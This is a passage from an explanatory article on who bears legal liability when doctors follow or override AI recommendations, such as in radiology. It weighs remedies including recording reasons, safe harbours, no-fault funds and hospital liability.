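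Doctors may also fear blame for following the AI. In Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*, Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, says a doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting a good recommendation, or may become a "liability sink", the easiest person to sue, for following a bad one.

None of the experiments measured whether fear of liability changes what doctors do. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively, but the survey was not about AI. Employers and insurers pay most claims. A recruiter, for example, is unlikely ever to pay an applicant compensation herself, so her manager's reaction will usually matter more to her than liability law.

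### Which remedies would help?

Recording reasons is the easiest remedy. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites advice that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. A note such as "Scar, unchanged since 2024 scan" takes seconds to write and shows that the radiologist checked. Good records matter particularly in Germany, where gaps in medical documentation can shift the burden of proof to the doctor or hospital. For high-stakes decisions, Madeira and colleagues recommend recording reasons for both following and overriding an output, which also avoids making agreement the easier choice.

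A safe harbour would protect doctors who reasonably rely on certified AI. The three bioethics councils call this the "reliance model" and acknowledge that it could lead to over-reliance. If it protected only doctors who follow the output, it would worsen the imbalance in liability between them and doctors who override it. The councils suggest limiting it with a duty to intervene when an output is clearly wrong, but that would not help a doctor who has good reasons to override a plausible output and turns out to be mistaken. A safe harbour would have to cover reasoned decisions both to follow an output and to override it.

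**Insurance or a no-fault fund** would compensate patients without having to blame the doctor. France already has a national fund for serious medical accidents without fault, generally when they cause permanent disability above 24% or temporary disability of at least six months. Caterini and colleagues think it could help when nobody can explain what went wrong inside an AI system. It fits a missed tumour less well, because most of the harm comes from the disease, not a medical procedure. Madeira and colleagues add that a fund may weaken the incentive to prevent mistakes unless it can recover money from those responsible.

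Making the organisation liable is the most promising change. The three councils recommend that hospitals should by default pay for harm linked to the AI they use, and should be able to recover the money from the doctor only for gross negligence or intent. The hospital could then seek a contribution from the manufacturer. This fits the evidence on oversight, since the hospital chooses the software and sets the workload. It also resembles the strict liability Bertolini proposed in his study for the European Parliament.

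But the hospital would still have a financial reason to want its radiologists to agree with the AI, because it could recover from the manufacturer only when the AI was wrong. It might tell them never to dismiss an alarm. Individual doctors would also face pressure again if courts treated any override of a certified system as gross negligence. Legislators could prevent this by specifying that a documented, medically defensible override is not gross negligence, even if it later proves wrong.
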